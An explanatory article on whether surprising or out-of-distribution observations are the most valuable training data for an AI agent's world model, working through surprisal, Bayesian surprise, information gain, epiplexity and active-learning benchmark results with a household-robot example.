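# Are surprising or out-of-distribution inputs the most valuable training data for an AI agent's model of its environment?

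## What does it mean for an observation to surprise a learning agent?

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts what the agent will observe next, given its past observations and its actions. Agents learn such models from experience by acting, recording what happens, and adjusting the model where its predictions were wrong. Collecting experience takes time and electricity, so it matters which experiences an agent collects and which it learns from. One old idea is that agents learn the most from surprising experiences, since they seem to gain little from observing what they could already predict. Researchers have built exploration methods and data-selection rules on versions of this idea. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "surprising" means, and researchers use the word for several different quantities.

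### An agent that predicts

The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people have applied it to predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that output future observations and actions together. Zhu's own definition covers most of these. Robotics researchers tend to prefer a narrower one. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes models that only generate plausible video and focuses mainly on models that predict what follows from a given action. A world model in this narrower sense need not involve images. In the experiments in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), a language model serves as the world model of a text-only environment, predicting the next observation from a prompt that contains the history, the current observation and the action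 just taken.

For example, a household robot that vacuums and tidies might learn its world model in three flats, all with hard floors and wooden doors. At each moment it has a camera image and readings from its wheels and bumper. It picks an action, such as rolling half a metre forward, and the model predicts the next readings before the real ones arrive.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes a typical version of what happens next. The agent measures the gap between the predicted observation and the real one. It stores the observation, the action and the next observation together in a replay buffer, the store of past experience from which it draws its training batches. After a fixed number of steps, it refits the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine the predictions) to the data in the buffer. So a surprise may not affect the model until a later refit, when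 it is mixed in with many unsurprising records.

### Surprisal, and surprise that changes beliefs

Surprisal puts a number on the mismatch. If the model gave probability p to the observation that then arrived, the surprisal of that observation is

surprisal = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. Suppose the bedroom door stands open as often as shut, and the model's probabilities match. Finding it open carries 1 bit. An observation with probability 1/100 carries about 6.64 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 carries exactly 10, because 1024 is ten doublings. Each halving of the probability adds a bit, and the surprisals of independent events add up, which is the reason for using a logarithm. An anomaly is an observation to which the current model gave a very low probability, whatever its cause: a rare event, a loose wire in a sensor, a new kind of object, somebody tampering.

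Surprisal shows whether an observation is unusual only when compared with a baseline. A fair die carries 2.58 bits whichever face comes up, so ten fair dice, read in order, always carry 25.8 bits. That is far more than the one-in-1024 event, even though nothing unusual has happened. The baseline is entropy, which *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* describes as the average surprisal of all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the ten dice, the entropy is also 25.8 bits. A sensible threshold for anomalies is therefore based on how far the surprisal exceeds the entropy of the prediction.

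Many agents don't output probabilities. The model that Hou and colleagues describe outputs one predicted observation, which they score by the logarithm of the mean squared error. In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) collected 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and worked out when they rank observations the same way. Squared error gives the same ranking as surprisal if the predictions follow a bell curve whose width is the same in every direction and every situation. When the width varies, the rankings can differ. For example, missing the target position by ten centimetres is ordinary on a wet floor and extraordinary on a dry one, but the squared error is the same.

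A more serious limitation of surprisal, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* stresses, is that it measures how predictable something was but not how useful or relevant it is. Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi proposed, measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to rival hypotheses about how its world works. It compares those probabilities before the observation (the prior) with those after it (the posterior), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Novelty or Surprise?* notes that Itti and Baldi used the name "wow" for the unit that corresponds to a twofold change in the probability of a hypothesis.

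The robot can show the difference. It comes across an unfamiliar wall switch, and its model gives even odds that pressing the switch will light the hall lamp. A little later it watches somebody toss a coin that it already models as fair. The lamp lights: 1 bit. The coin lands heads: 1 bit. But the lamp settled something. The hypothesis that this switch controls that lamp went from a half to nearly one, which is about one wow, while the coin left every hypothesis where it was. A second press of the switch will carry almost no surprisal. A second toss will carry 1 bit again, as will the thousandth. (An exact identity links surprisal to Bayesian surprise, and it accounts for the missing bit.)

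### Uncertainty that data can reduce

Before the press, the robot's uncertainty about the lamp was epistemic, meaning that it came from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. Its uncertainty about the coin was aleatoric, meaning that it came from randomness in the environment or the sensors, which no amount of data can remove. Designers of curious agents care about this distinction because an agent rewarded only for prediction error may keep watching the coin indefinitely, a failure they call the noisy-TV problem.

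The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty is aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, notes that measuring extra features can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. A robot with a camera fast enough to track the tosser's thumb, for example, might predict the toss better than a robot without one.

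*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends dropping the aleatoric-epistemic distinction because researchers have used the two terms for too many different quantities. In the framework it proposes instead, how much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss function, the learning method, and the policy that gathers the data. For example, if a robot's policy never takes it into the kitchen, its uncertainty about the kitchen will not fall, however much data it gathers in the hall. The old terms are still useful if "reducible" is understood to mean reducible by a particular learner, with the sensors it has, in the places it goes.

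### Surprising and out-of-distribution are different properties

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the one that produced the training data. For the robot, that covers whatever it meets in kinds of homes that the three flats did not include. Surprising inputs and OOD inputs overlap, but they are not the same, although people often use the terms as synonyms. Surprisal depends on the probability the model gave an outcome, whereas OOD status depends only on how the source of an input compares with the source of the training data, so someone who knew both sources could determine it without running the model.

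All four combinations occur:

| | The model gave the outcome a very low probability | The outcome was about as probable as the model's prediction implied |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution input** | The robot presses a familiar switch and the bulb burns out, as bulbs did once in 1,024 presses in the training flats. 10 bits. | A fair die lands on four. 2.58 bits, like every other face. |
| **OOD input** | The robot meets its first glass door. The model treats it as an open doorway and gives a collision probability 1/1024. The robot hits the glass. 10 bits. | The robot enters a flat with orange walls, a colour absent from its training. It rolls forward and ends up where the model predicted with probability 0.99. About 0.01 bits. |

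The burnt-out bulb and the glass door are both 10-bit surprises, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the model was wrong. Its prediction about the bulb was about right, because a burnt-out bulb should turn up once in 1,024 presses, but its prediction about the door was wrong.

The glass door surprised the robot only on impact. Until then the model's predictions were confident, so nothing in its output marked the situation as unusual. If the robot had turned aside a metre short of the glass, it would have registered no surprise, and the mistake would have stayed in the model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* warns that uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether to trust a model, and it objects to the widespread assumption that epistemic uncertainty rises as inputs move away from the training data. Looking for inputs that seem improbable in themselves is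 not a dependable fix either. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) notes that unrepresentative inputs can be hard to identify by their probability density when the inputs are high-dimensional, as camera images are.

Whether an input is OOD also depends on the training set. Zhu treats different homes, restaurants and offices as separate environments that share a structure but differ in configuration. A robot that had learned in ten thousand homes would very likely have seen glass doors already, so another one would be an ordinary input.

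### Three decisions inside one claim

"Surprising data are the most valuable" can be advice about where an agent should go, which of its records it should train on, or how strongly it should react to a single observation. The agent has different information available for each of these decisions.

Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, studied simulated agents that move between discrete states, such as the 36 rooms of a random maze with four unreliable moves and transporters in some of the walls. The room an agent occupies limits what it can observe next, so learning about a distant room requires planning several moves ahead. An agent choosing where to go cannot rank its options by surprisal, because the outcomes have not happened yet. It must use a forecast instead, such as expected information gain, which is the Bayesian surprise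 of an action averaged over its possible outcomes.

When an agent chooses which records to train on, it already has their outcomes. By evening the household robot might hold 50,000 records and have time to train on 5,000 of them. It can compute the surprisal of every record under its current model and sort the records by that value. Active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, is an intermediate case. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which an algorithm picks an input from a pool, acquires its label, updates the model and repeats. The inputs are all available from the start, but the algorithm has to guess what the model would learn from each label.

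The agent must also decide how much to adjust its model. After hitting one glass door, the robot could lower its estimated probability of safe passage for every doorway, for this doorway only, or for none if the bumper sensor is faulty. Modirshanechi and colleagues give the example of someone who expects a warm morning from the forecast, opens the curtains to find snow, and must then decide how far to trust the forecast in future. In their mathematical model, the size of the adjustment depends partly on how likely the rules of the environment are to change without warning.

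A good answer to one of these questions may be a bad answer to another. If a loose wire caused the bump, the robot has good reason to test the doorway again, but no reason to train on the record a thousand times. Similarly, an experiment in selecting examples from a fixed dataset is weak evidence about where a robot should drive, because the dataset already determines which situations the learner can see.

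### What "most valuable" means

The claim also needs a measure of value. Here, the most valuable data is the data that, per sample, most reduces later prediction error or most improves task performance in the situations the agent will face. We measure later error because training on the bump will nearly always improve the prediction of that same bump, and we want to know whether prediction also improves at doorways the robot has not yet encountered. We measure value per sample because a record's value depends on what the learner already knows. The robot learned something from the first press of the wall switch that it will not learn from the fiftieth.

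An agent's prediction error and its task performance do not always improve together. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a plausible prediction of the future establishes neither that the model responds faithfully to actions nor that it helps with decisions. A cleaning robot could learn to predict exactly how the curtains flutter and clean no better for it. Conversely, one record of what happens at the top of the stairs might barely change its average error and still prevent a damaging fall. Little and Sommer report that the two measures agreed in their experiments, where more efficient explorers also did better at navigation and at gathering rewards. However, their worlds had only 10 to 36 states, and in a world that small there is little to learn that is irrelevant to navigation.

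The condition about the situations the agent will face matters most. Little and Sommer measure learning by "missing information". For every combination of state and action, they compute the KL divergence between the true probabilities of what comes next and the model's, then add up the results. In the maze, that makes 144 terms, all with equal weight. In a home, this sum would count a cupboard that the robot opens once a year as heavily as the hallway. Equal weighting is reasonable if the agent has no idea which situations it will face, but wasteful if it will spend all its time in the hallway.

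In an extreme example of this waste from Bickford Smith and colleagues, a learner has to predict an unknown curve between 0 and 1 but measures it at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². Under their assumptions, the curve's values at distant points are almost unrelated. As M grows, the information the learner gains about the curve as a whole rises without limit, while the information it gains about the stretch between 0 and 1 falls to zero. They propose scoring a candidate by how much its label should reveal about inputs drawn from a target distribution, the inputs on which the model will have to perform. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) similarly reports that scores rewarding information about the model's parameters tend to favour inputs far from the data already seen.

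That tendency helps if the agent will encounter those far-off inputs. If the robot's owner is about to move it to an office full of glass partitions, the collision with the glass door may be the most useful record in its buffer, but the same record is almost useless if the robot is going back to three flats with wooden doors, even though its surprise is still 10 bits.

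## Does a more surprising observation carry more to learn?

The glass door and the burnt-out bulb each gave the household robot 10 bits of surprisal, but only the door exposed a mistake in its model. Surprisal therefore doesn't measure how much there is to learn from an observation. Still, there are good reasons to expect an agent to learn more from more surprising observations, and a short calculation shows exactly how far this is true.

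### Why expected outcomes change a model so little

Consider a neural network that predicts which of several outcomes will come next. It computes a raw score for each outcome and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. The usual training loss, log loss, is just the surprisal of what happened, in natural logarithms instead of bits. Training adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the size of the adjustment depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes. For each raw score the gradient is

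gradient = predicted probability − outcome

where "outcome" is 1 for the thing that happened and 0 for everything else.

If a network gives a probability of 0.99 to a door staying shut, and the door stays shut, the gradient on that outcome's score is −0.01, so training barely changes the network. If it had given the same outcome a probability of 0.01, the gradient would be −0.99, which is 99 times as large. An agent that spends its training time on outcomes it already predicts well therefore wastes most of that time. This is a good argument that more surprising observations carry more to learn, and it is correct but incomplete.

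The gradient doesn't grow in proportion to surprisal, though, because its size on any one score cannot exceed 1. Outcomes with probabilities 1/100 and 1/1024 differ by more than 3 bits of surprisal, but their gradients are −0.990 and −0.999. A large gradient also doesn't mean that the model needs correcting. The robot's model assigned a burnt-out bulb exactly the right probability, 1/1024. When a bulb burns out, the gradient on that outcome's score is −1023/1024, close to the maximum size. On each of the 1,023 uneventful presses, it is +1/1024. The gradients over all 1,024 presses add up to zero, so the model ends roughly where it began, as it should, but only if the training data still include the uneventful presses.

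Bayes' rule gives a second argument for the claim, because beliefs move most when the outcome was unlikely under the favoured hypothesis. Suppose the robot comes to an unfamiliar door. It assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that the door is kept locked, in which case a push opens it 1% of the time because somebody forgot to turn the key. It assigns the other 5% to the hypothesis that the door is usually unlocked, in which case a push works 90% of the time. If the door stays shut, as the robot expects, its confidence that the door is kept locked rises to 99.5%. If the door opens, that confidence falls to 17%.

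However, an observation that is unlikely under the favoured hypothesis changes the robot's beliefs only if its probability is different under the other hypothesis. The door opening was 90 times as probable under "usually open" as under "locked", and that ratio changed the robot's beliefs. If a car alarm had gone off down the street as the robot pushed, the odds on "locked" would have stayed at 19 to 1, because the alarm was equally improbable under both hypotheses.

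### Surprisal as a ceiling

Bayes' rule also yields the exact relation between surprisal and Bayesian surprise. Write h for a hypothesis and x for the observation. The rule is

p(h | x) = p(h) · p(x | h) / p(x)

Dividing both sides by p(h) and taking logarithms gives

log₂ [p(h | x) / p(h)] = −log₂ p(x) − [−log₂ p(x | h)]

Now average both sides over the hypotheses, giving each its posterior probability as a weight. The left side becomes the KL divergence between posterior and prior, which is the Bayesian surprise. The first term on the right is the surprisal, and averaging leaves it alone because it doesn't depend on h. So

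Bayesian surprise = surprisal − surprisal that remains, on average, under the posterior

The last term is how surprising the observation would be to someone who already knew which hypothesis was true, averaged over the hypotheses according to the agent's current beliefs. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* states the same identity as a sum, in which surprisal is the total and this term is called "perceived uncertainty".

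For the door, the robot's overall probability of an opening was 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0545, so an opening carries 4.20 bits of surprisal. It would carry 6.64 bits for someone who knew the door was locked and 0.15 bits for someone who knew it was usually open. Averaging those two values with the posterior weights of 17% and 83% gives 1.28 bits. The Bayesian surprise is the 4.20 bits minus this average, which is 2.91 bits when calculated from the unrounded values. A door that stays shut carries 0.08 bits of surprisal and 0.05 bits of Bayesian surprise.

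When outcomes are discrete, no probability exceeds 1, so the remaining surprisal is never negative and Bayesian surprise cannot exceed surprisal. An observation with 0.08 bits of surprisal therefore cannot shift an agent's beliefs by more than 0.08 bits, which supports dismissing the unsurprising part of its experience. But an observation with high surprisal may still teach the agent nothing. For example, a robot may know that a screen shows one of 1,024 images at random, all equally likely. Every image carries 10 bits of surprisal, but every hypothesis the robot holds gives every image the same probability, so all 10 bits remain and the robot learns nothing. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells a similar example from Itti and Baldi, which uses television static.

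At the opposite extreme, the robot tries a keypad lock with 1,024 possible codes, all equally likely as far as it knows. The first code it enters opens the lock. This outcome also carries 10 bits of surprisal, but the robot learns all 10 bits because it now knows the code. Surprisal equals learning here because each hypothesis about the code predicted a definite outcome. The claim that surprising data teach most holds exactly in such noiseless worlds and weakens as the hypotheses allow for more randomness.

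An agent cannot compute Bayesian surprise from its predictions alone. Modirshanechi and colleagues classify surprisal as depending only on the overall probability of the observation, whereas Bayesian surprise requires the agent's full set of beliefs. Suppose a second robot is certain that its latch is faulty and gives way on 5.45% of pushes, so that it makes the same predictions for the next push as the first robot. When the door opens, the surprisal is 4.20 bits for both robots, but the first robot's beliefs change by 2.91 bits and the second robot's do not change.

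The ceiling holds only if the outcomes are discrete, because for a continuous reading, such as a distance, p is a probability density and can be greater than 1. Suppose the robot believes that a wall is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 metre away, and it measures the distance with a sensor accurate to about a millimetre. In metres, the predicted density is 1 and the surprisal is 0 bits, yet the robot learns about 8 bits. In millimetres, the surprisal is about 10 bits, but the robot still learns about 8.

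The other condition concerns the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) puts the prior first and averages over the prior probabilities. Under that convention, the keypad's opening has infinite Bayesian surprise because it reduced the probability of 1,023 codes to zero, but its surprisal is still 10 bits. The calculations here put the posterior first, as *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does.

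*Of Bits and Wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2009) also reports that Bayesian surprise falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Suppose the robot starts with no idea how a coin is biased. The first toss carries 1 bit of surprisal and moves the robot's beliefs by 0.28 bits. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next toss still carries 1 bit of surprisal but moves the robot's beliefs by about 0.007 bits. After 1,000 evenly split tosses, the next one moves them by about 0.0007 bits.

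Wang and colleagues argue that this decline is a weakness, because an agent with a long history becomes stubborn and may overlook a rare observation that matters. Their example is the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. A physicist who held a general belief about particle lifetimes would hardly have changed it after one such event. But the size of the update depends on which hypotheses the physicist considers. If one of them had been "there is a kind of particle we have not seen", a single long-lived particle could have greatly raised its probability, just as one opening raised "usually open" from 5% to 83%.

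### Choosing before the outcome is known

A robot standing in front of the door can decide to push it, but it can't decide that the door will open, so it has to choose by expected information gain. For one push that is

0.0545 × 2.91 + 0.9455 × 0.05 ≈ 0.205 bits

About 77% of what the robot can expect to learn from a push comes from the rare outcome, which happens about once in 18 tries. In that sense, the claim is right about where most of the learning is. The other 17 or so pushes will each bring about 0.05 bits at first, and the robot has to make the first push without knowing which outcome it will get.

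Averaging the identity over outcomes gives the expected information gain in a more convenient form. The surprisal averages to the entropy of the agent's prediction. The remaining surprisal averages to the entropy that the outcome would have if the agent knew the true hypothesis, weighted by the prior. So

expected information gain = predictive entropy − expected noise entropy

This difference is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the outcome, which is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace the quantity to Lindley's 1956 work. Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, noise entropy measures the aleatoric part, and their difference measures the epistemic part.

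The table compares four things the robot could do next. One is to press the wall switch. The robot had never pressed it and estimated a 50% chance that it would light the hall lamp. If the switch controls the lamp, pressing it lights the lamp every time.

| Action | Surprisal of the most surprising outcome | Predictive entropy | Expected noise entropy | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
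| Press the untested wall switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Push the door | 4.20 bits | 0.305 bits | 0.100 bits | 0.205 bits |
| Enter one code on the keypad | 10 bits | 0.011 bits | 0 | 0.011 bits |
| Look at the random screen | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |

A robot that seeks the most unpredictable outcome will watch the screen. If it instead seeks the largest possible change in its beliefs, it will guess codes at the keypad, because a correct guess would yield 10 bits, more than any other action on the list could. But on average a guess yields only 0.011 bits, about an eighteenth of what a push on the door yields. The wall switch is the best choice, although none of its outcomes is very surprising.

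Subtracting noise matters even in very simple environments. In one of the artificial worlds that Little and Sommer built, the first action in each state always leads to the same next state, the second leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the third leads to one of three with equal probability. An agent that fully understands this world still gets 1.58 bits of surprisal each time it takes the third action, but its expected information gain from all three actions is zero. Caron and colleagues prove more generally that exploration bonuses based on information gain converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment. Bonuses based on prediction error can stay above zero.

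Information gain equals the fall in the agent's uncertainty on average, but not necessarily for a single observation. Before the push, the robot was 95% sure that the door was locked, and the entropy of its beliefs was 0.29 bits. After the door opened, it was 83% sure that the door was unlocked, and the entropy had risen to 0.67 bits. The robot gained 2.91 bits of information even though it became less certain. A rule that rewarded it for each drop in entropy would have penalised the most informative outcome available.

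Little and Sommer measure expected gain as the expected change in the agent's predictions, rather than in its beliefs about hypotheses. This "predicted information gain" is closer to what we want from a world model. For the door it is 0.156 bits, compared with 0.205 when measured on beliefs, because part of what the robot learns about the lock does not affect its prediction for the next push.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

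All of this measures how far beliefs move, not whether they move towards the truth. Even when the robot considers the true hypothesis, one observation can mislead it. If its prior is accurate, 17% of the doors that open on the first push are normally locked doors that somebody forgot to lock, and each of those will leave the robot with a worse model.

Little and Sommer prove that Bayesian updating nevertheless gives the best available predictions on average, in the sense that it minimises the expected missing information. But the proof assumes that the environment was drawn from the learner's prior. They met this assumption in their experiments by generating each world from a known distribution and giving the agents that distribution as their prior, which nobody can do for a robot in a real home.

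Suppose the door has a worn latch and really opens on 10% of pushes, a rate that none of the robot's hypotheses includes. By luck, its initial prediction of 5.45% is close, and the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predicted ones is only 0.02 bits. When the door then opens, the robot's beliefs shift by 2.91 bits, which is a large Bayesian surprise. But its model becomes much worse, as the predicted chance of an opening rises to 74% and the divergence rises to 1.35 bits.

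More pushes will undo that mistake but will not produce a good model. Over many pushes, the robot will settle on "locked", because that is the closer of its two hypotheses to the truth. It will then be confident that the door opens 1% of the time, and the divergence will be 0.21 bits, about nine times what it was before the robot touched the door.

A large Bayesian surprise is therefore good evidence of improvement only if the agent's hypotheses include one close to the truth. The agent is most likely to lack such a hypothesis in unfamiliar places, which is also where it gets its biggest surprises.

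### Structure that a limited learner cannot extract

The calculations so far also assume a learner that can work out the consequences of every hypothesis. Suppose the images on the random screen actually come from a cryptographic pseudorandom generator with a secret 256-bit seed, and the screen shows a million of them. An observer with unlimited computing power could test every possible seed. It would find the first 26 or so images surprising, at 10 bits each, and all of that surprisal would be information about the seed. It could then predict the remaining images. A robot with an ordinary computer would get 10 bits of surprisal from each of the million images and never get better at predicting them.

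Standard information theory has no way to express this difference, since it counts only 256 bits of entropy in the whole sequence. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose two quantities that do depend on the learner's computing power. They start from the minimum description length principle, by which the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and the data encoded with the model's help. They then admit only models that run within a time limit T. If P is a program that assigns probabilities to data X, and |P| is its length in bits, the best program P* is the one that minimises

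|P| + average of log₂ (1 / P(X))

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure the learner can extract and store in a model. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the surprisal that remains with the best model the learner has enough compute to run.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial-time learner, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has close to the maximum time-bounded entropy, but its epiplexity is close to a small constant. A repetitive pattern such as 010101 scores low on both because a very short program describes it completely. Epiplexity is high only when a model can learn to predict the data at least partly and must become complicated to do so.

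They illustrate this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They started rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30, the loss never improved, so time-bounded entropy was high and there was no epiplexity. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are deterministic and can be written in one line. A learner that ranked its data by prediction error would have chosen rule 30, from which it could learn nothing.

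Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve. They record each new batch's surprisal before the network trains on it, subtract the surprisal that the finished network gives the same batch, and add up the differences. The result is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss.

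Suppose a network's loss starts at 10 bits per record. If it stays there for 10,000 records, the area is zero. If it falls steadily to zero over the first 20 records, the area is 100 bits. If it falls steadily to 4 bits over all 10,000 records, the area is 30,000 bits, even though the network ends with far worse predictions than in the second case. The area resembles the subtraction in the surprisal identity, carried out over a whole training run. It is the learner's surprise at each record when it arrived, minus the surprise those records would still cause at the end.

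Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss-curve method is a heuristic. Their more rigorous alternative trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the KL divergence between the two at each step. This typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The loss-curve estimates were usually several times larger than the rigorous ones, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly in the groups tested. Finzi and colleagues say this agreement is not guaranteed elsewhere.

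In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues found that the more surprising version of the same data contained more for a network to learn. They trained networks on chess games written in two orders. The first order gave the moves and then the final position of the pieces, which a network can work out by tracking the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the network had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, their measure of how much there is to learn. With small computing budgets, the two orders no longer differed in epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the networks then learned only surface statistics common to both orders.

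The chess result and the automata suggest that difficulty is a poor guide to how much there is to learn unless one knows what the learner is capable of. As computing power grows, epiplexity typically rises and time-bounded entropy falls, because a larger model can find structure in what a smaller one had to treat as noise. Finzi and colleagues report that the epiplexity of a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than its random content. If the same is true of a robot's camera images, nearly all the surprisal in its replay buffer is useless to it.

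Epiplexity also has limits as a measure of value. It describes a whole dataset, not a single observation, so an agent can't use it to judge how much it could learn from one collision. Finzi and colleagues have applied it to data selection, reasoning that structure learned from one source can be reused on others, but they stress that it doesn't guarantee better performance on any specific task. It measures how much structure a model has extracted, whether or not that structure is relevant.

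### Watching whether understanding grows

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in work on automated laboratories, where a system chooses its own experiments. They argue that surprisal and Bayesian surprise score observations one at a time, so neither can show whether the system is learning over time. They propose Mutual Information Surprise, which tracks the mutual information between the system's inputs and outputs, or how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output.

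With clean data, estimates of this quantity start too low and rise towards the true value as data accumulate, so a steady rise is a sign of learning. Wang and colleagues compare the estimate after n observations with the estimate after m more. If the system and the sampling haven't changed, the estimate should grow by about log((n + m)/n), and they derive a margin of error around that figure. They call growth above the margin "enlightenment" and growth below it "frustration".

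Tests of the measure used a simple function, the remainder when a number is divided by 10, and started from 100 samples. When the system then observed the same input and output 100 times, the measure fell below its lower bound. It also fell below that bound when the outputs were replaced with random digits. This case matters most here because the inputs were new and the outputs unpredictable, but there was nothing to learn. When noise present at the start was removed, the measure rose above its upper bound. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise fluctuated erratically in most of these tests.

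The comparison somewhat favours the new measure. Wang and colleagues computed the two older ones from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that, in the form they used, assumes outputs vary smoothly. The test function repeatedly climbs to 9 and drops back to 0, so a poor choice of model probably caused some of the erratic behaviour. Their derivation also assumes far fewer new observations than old ones, but in the repetition test the numbers became equal.

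A high score doesn't prove understanding either. In another test, the system sampled very widely scattered inputs, and the measure rose above its upper bound although the underlying function hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues treat that result as a warning of overconfident exploration. Their method first checks whether the inputs, the outputs or the relation between them caused a change, then responds accordingly.

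Their method also ignores any observation that stands alone, on the grounds that nobody can tell from a single observation whether it is informative or an error. A robot that hit a glass door for the first time would have to try the doorway again before this measure could register anything.

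## Do models learn faster from the most surprising examples in a dataset?

The cleanest way to test the value of surprise is with an existing dataset. Researchers train one model on examples it selects from the dataset and compare it with another trained on the same number of examples chosen at random. Random selection takes almost no computation, and it has proved hard to beat.

### Asking for the labels the model is least sure of

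In most of these tests, the learner has to choose examples before it sees their labels. Suppose the household robot's owner has 5,000 photographs of doorways but is willing to label only 200. The robot can't compute surprisal without the labels, but it can rank the photographs by how unsure it is of its prediction for each one, a method called uncertainty sampling.

Three scores are common. Least confidence is one minus the probability of the most likely label. The margin is the gap between the two most likely labels, and the learner picks the examples where that gap is smallest. The last score is the entropy of the model's prediction. With three possible labels, each score can pick a different photograph:

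| Photograph | Wooden door | Glass door | Mirror | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 1.07 bits |
| B | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 | **0.52** | 0.04 | 1.32 bits |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.50 bits** |

With only two possible labels, all three scores measure how close the prediction is to 50%, so they rank the photographs identically. They also put confident mistakes at the bottom of the ranking, such as a photograph of a glass door that the robot takes for an open passage.

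Even so, uncertainty sampling does well on small tables of numbers. *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification* (Lu, Li and Lin, 2023) compared 17 selection strategies with random choice on 26 two-class datasets. Every run started from 20 labelled examples, and each strategy was scored by its accuracy over the whole run, as labels accumulated. Uncertainty sampling came first on 18 datasets, where it beat random choice by 0.02 to 2.99 percentage points. Ten of the 17 strategies, including several far more elaborate than uncertainty sampling, showed no significant advantage over random choice.

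Lu and colleagues investigated why two earlier benchmarks disagreed about uncertainty sampling. The less favourable benchmark used logistic regression to choose the examples, then trained a different kind of model on them. Uncertainty sampling did better on 22 datasets when the same kind of model was used for both steps. How surprising an example is depends on the model, so examples that are hard for one model may be of little use for training another.

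The researchers also estimated how much better a selection rule could do by searching for a nearly ideal sequence of examples using the test answers, which a real selection rule would not have. On a dataset of sonar readings, the search scored 88.4%, compared with 77.6% for uncertainty sampling and 74.6% for random choice. Some of that gap comes from fitting the test set, but the rest suggests that the examples a model is unsure about are often not the ones it most needs.

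Examples that are hard for a model may also be hard for people to label correctly. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) tested whether labelling errors cancel the benefit of choosing hard examples. He trained a logistic regression on each of three datasets (tumour measurements, banknotes and events recorded by a gamma-ray telescope), adding labelled examples five at a time until there were 120. Over 100 paired runs with clean labels, choosing examples by margin beat choosing them at random by 1.77 percentage points on the tumours, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on the telescope data, averaged over the run.

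Uy then flipped up to 30% of the labels on average, either at random or more often for examples near the boundary between the classes. Errors near the boundary should hurt uncertainty sampling more than random errors, because it requests labels for examples there. On the tumour data they did, by 0.84 to 1.26 points at six of the eight noise rates. Uy found no such effect on the other two datasets at any noise rate, and the average advantage of uncertainty sampling did not turn negative in any condition. However, these errors were simulated, and real annotators may make more systematic ones.

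Even with clean labels, the advantage of uncertainty sampling over random choice depended on the number of labels and the measure of performance. On the tumour data, it peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.27 with 400. On the telescope data, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by 1.12 points. But when Uy capped false alarms at 1%, the Share of real gamma rays that the model detected was 3.2 points lower than with random choice, and with a cap of 10% it was 9.2 points lower. The telescope's documentation treats false alarms as the more serious mistake, so the detection rate under a cap is the measure that matters to its users.

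### Examples that the model cannot learn

Results are worse on more complex tasks. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. The tests used five models and four datasets, two of which were restricted to 20 possible answers in case the usual thousands of answers were the problem. The least-confidence method gave one model a slight edge on one of these restricted datasets. Overall, no method beat choosing examples at random, and several did worse.

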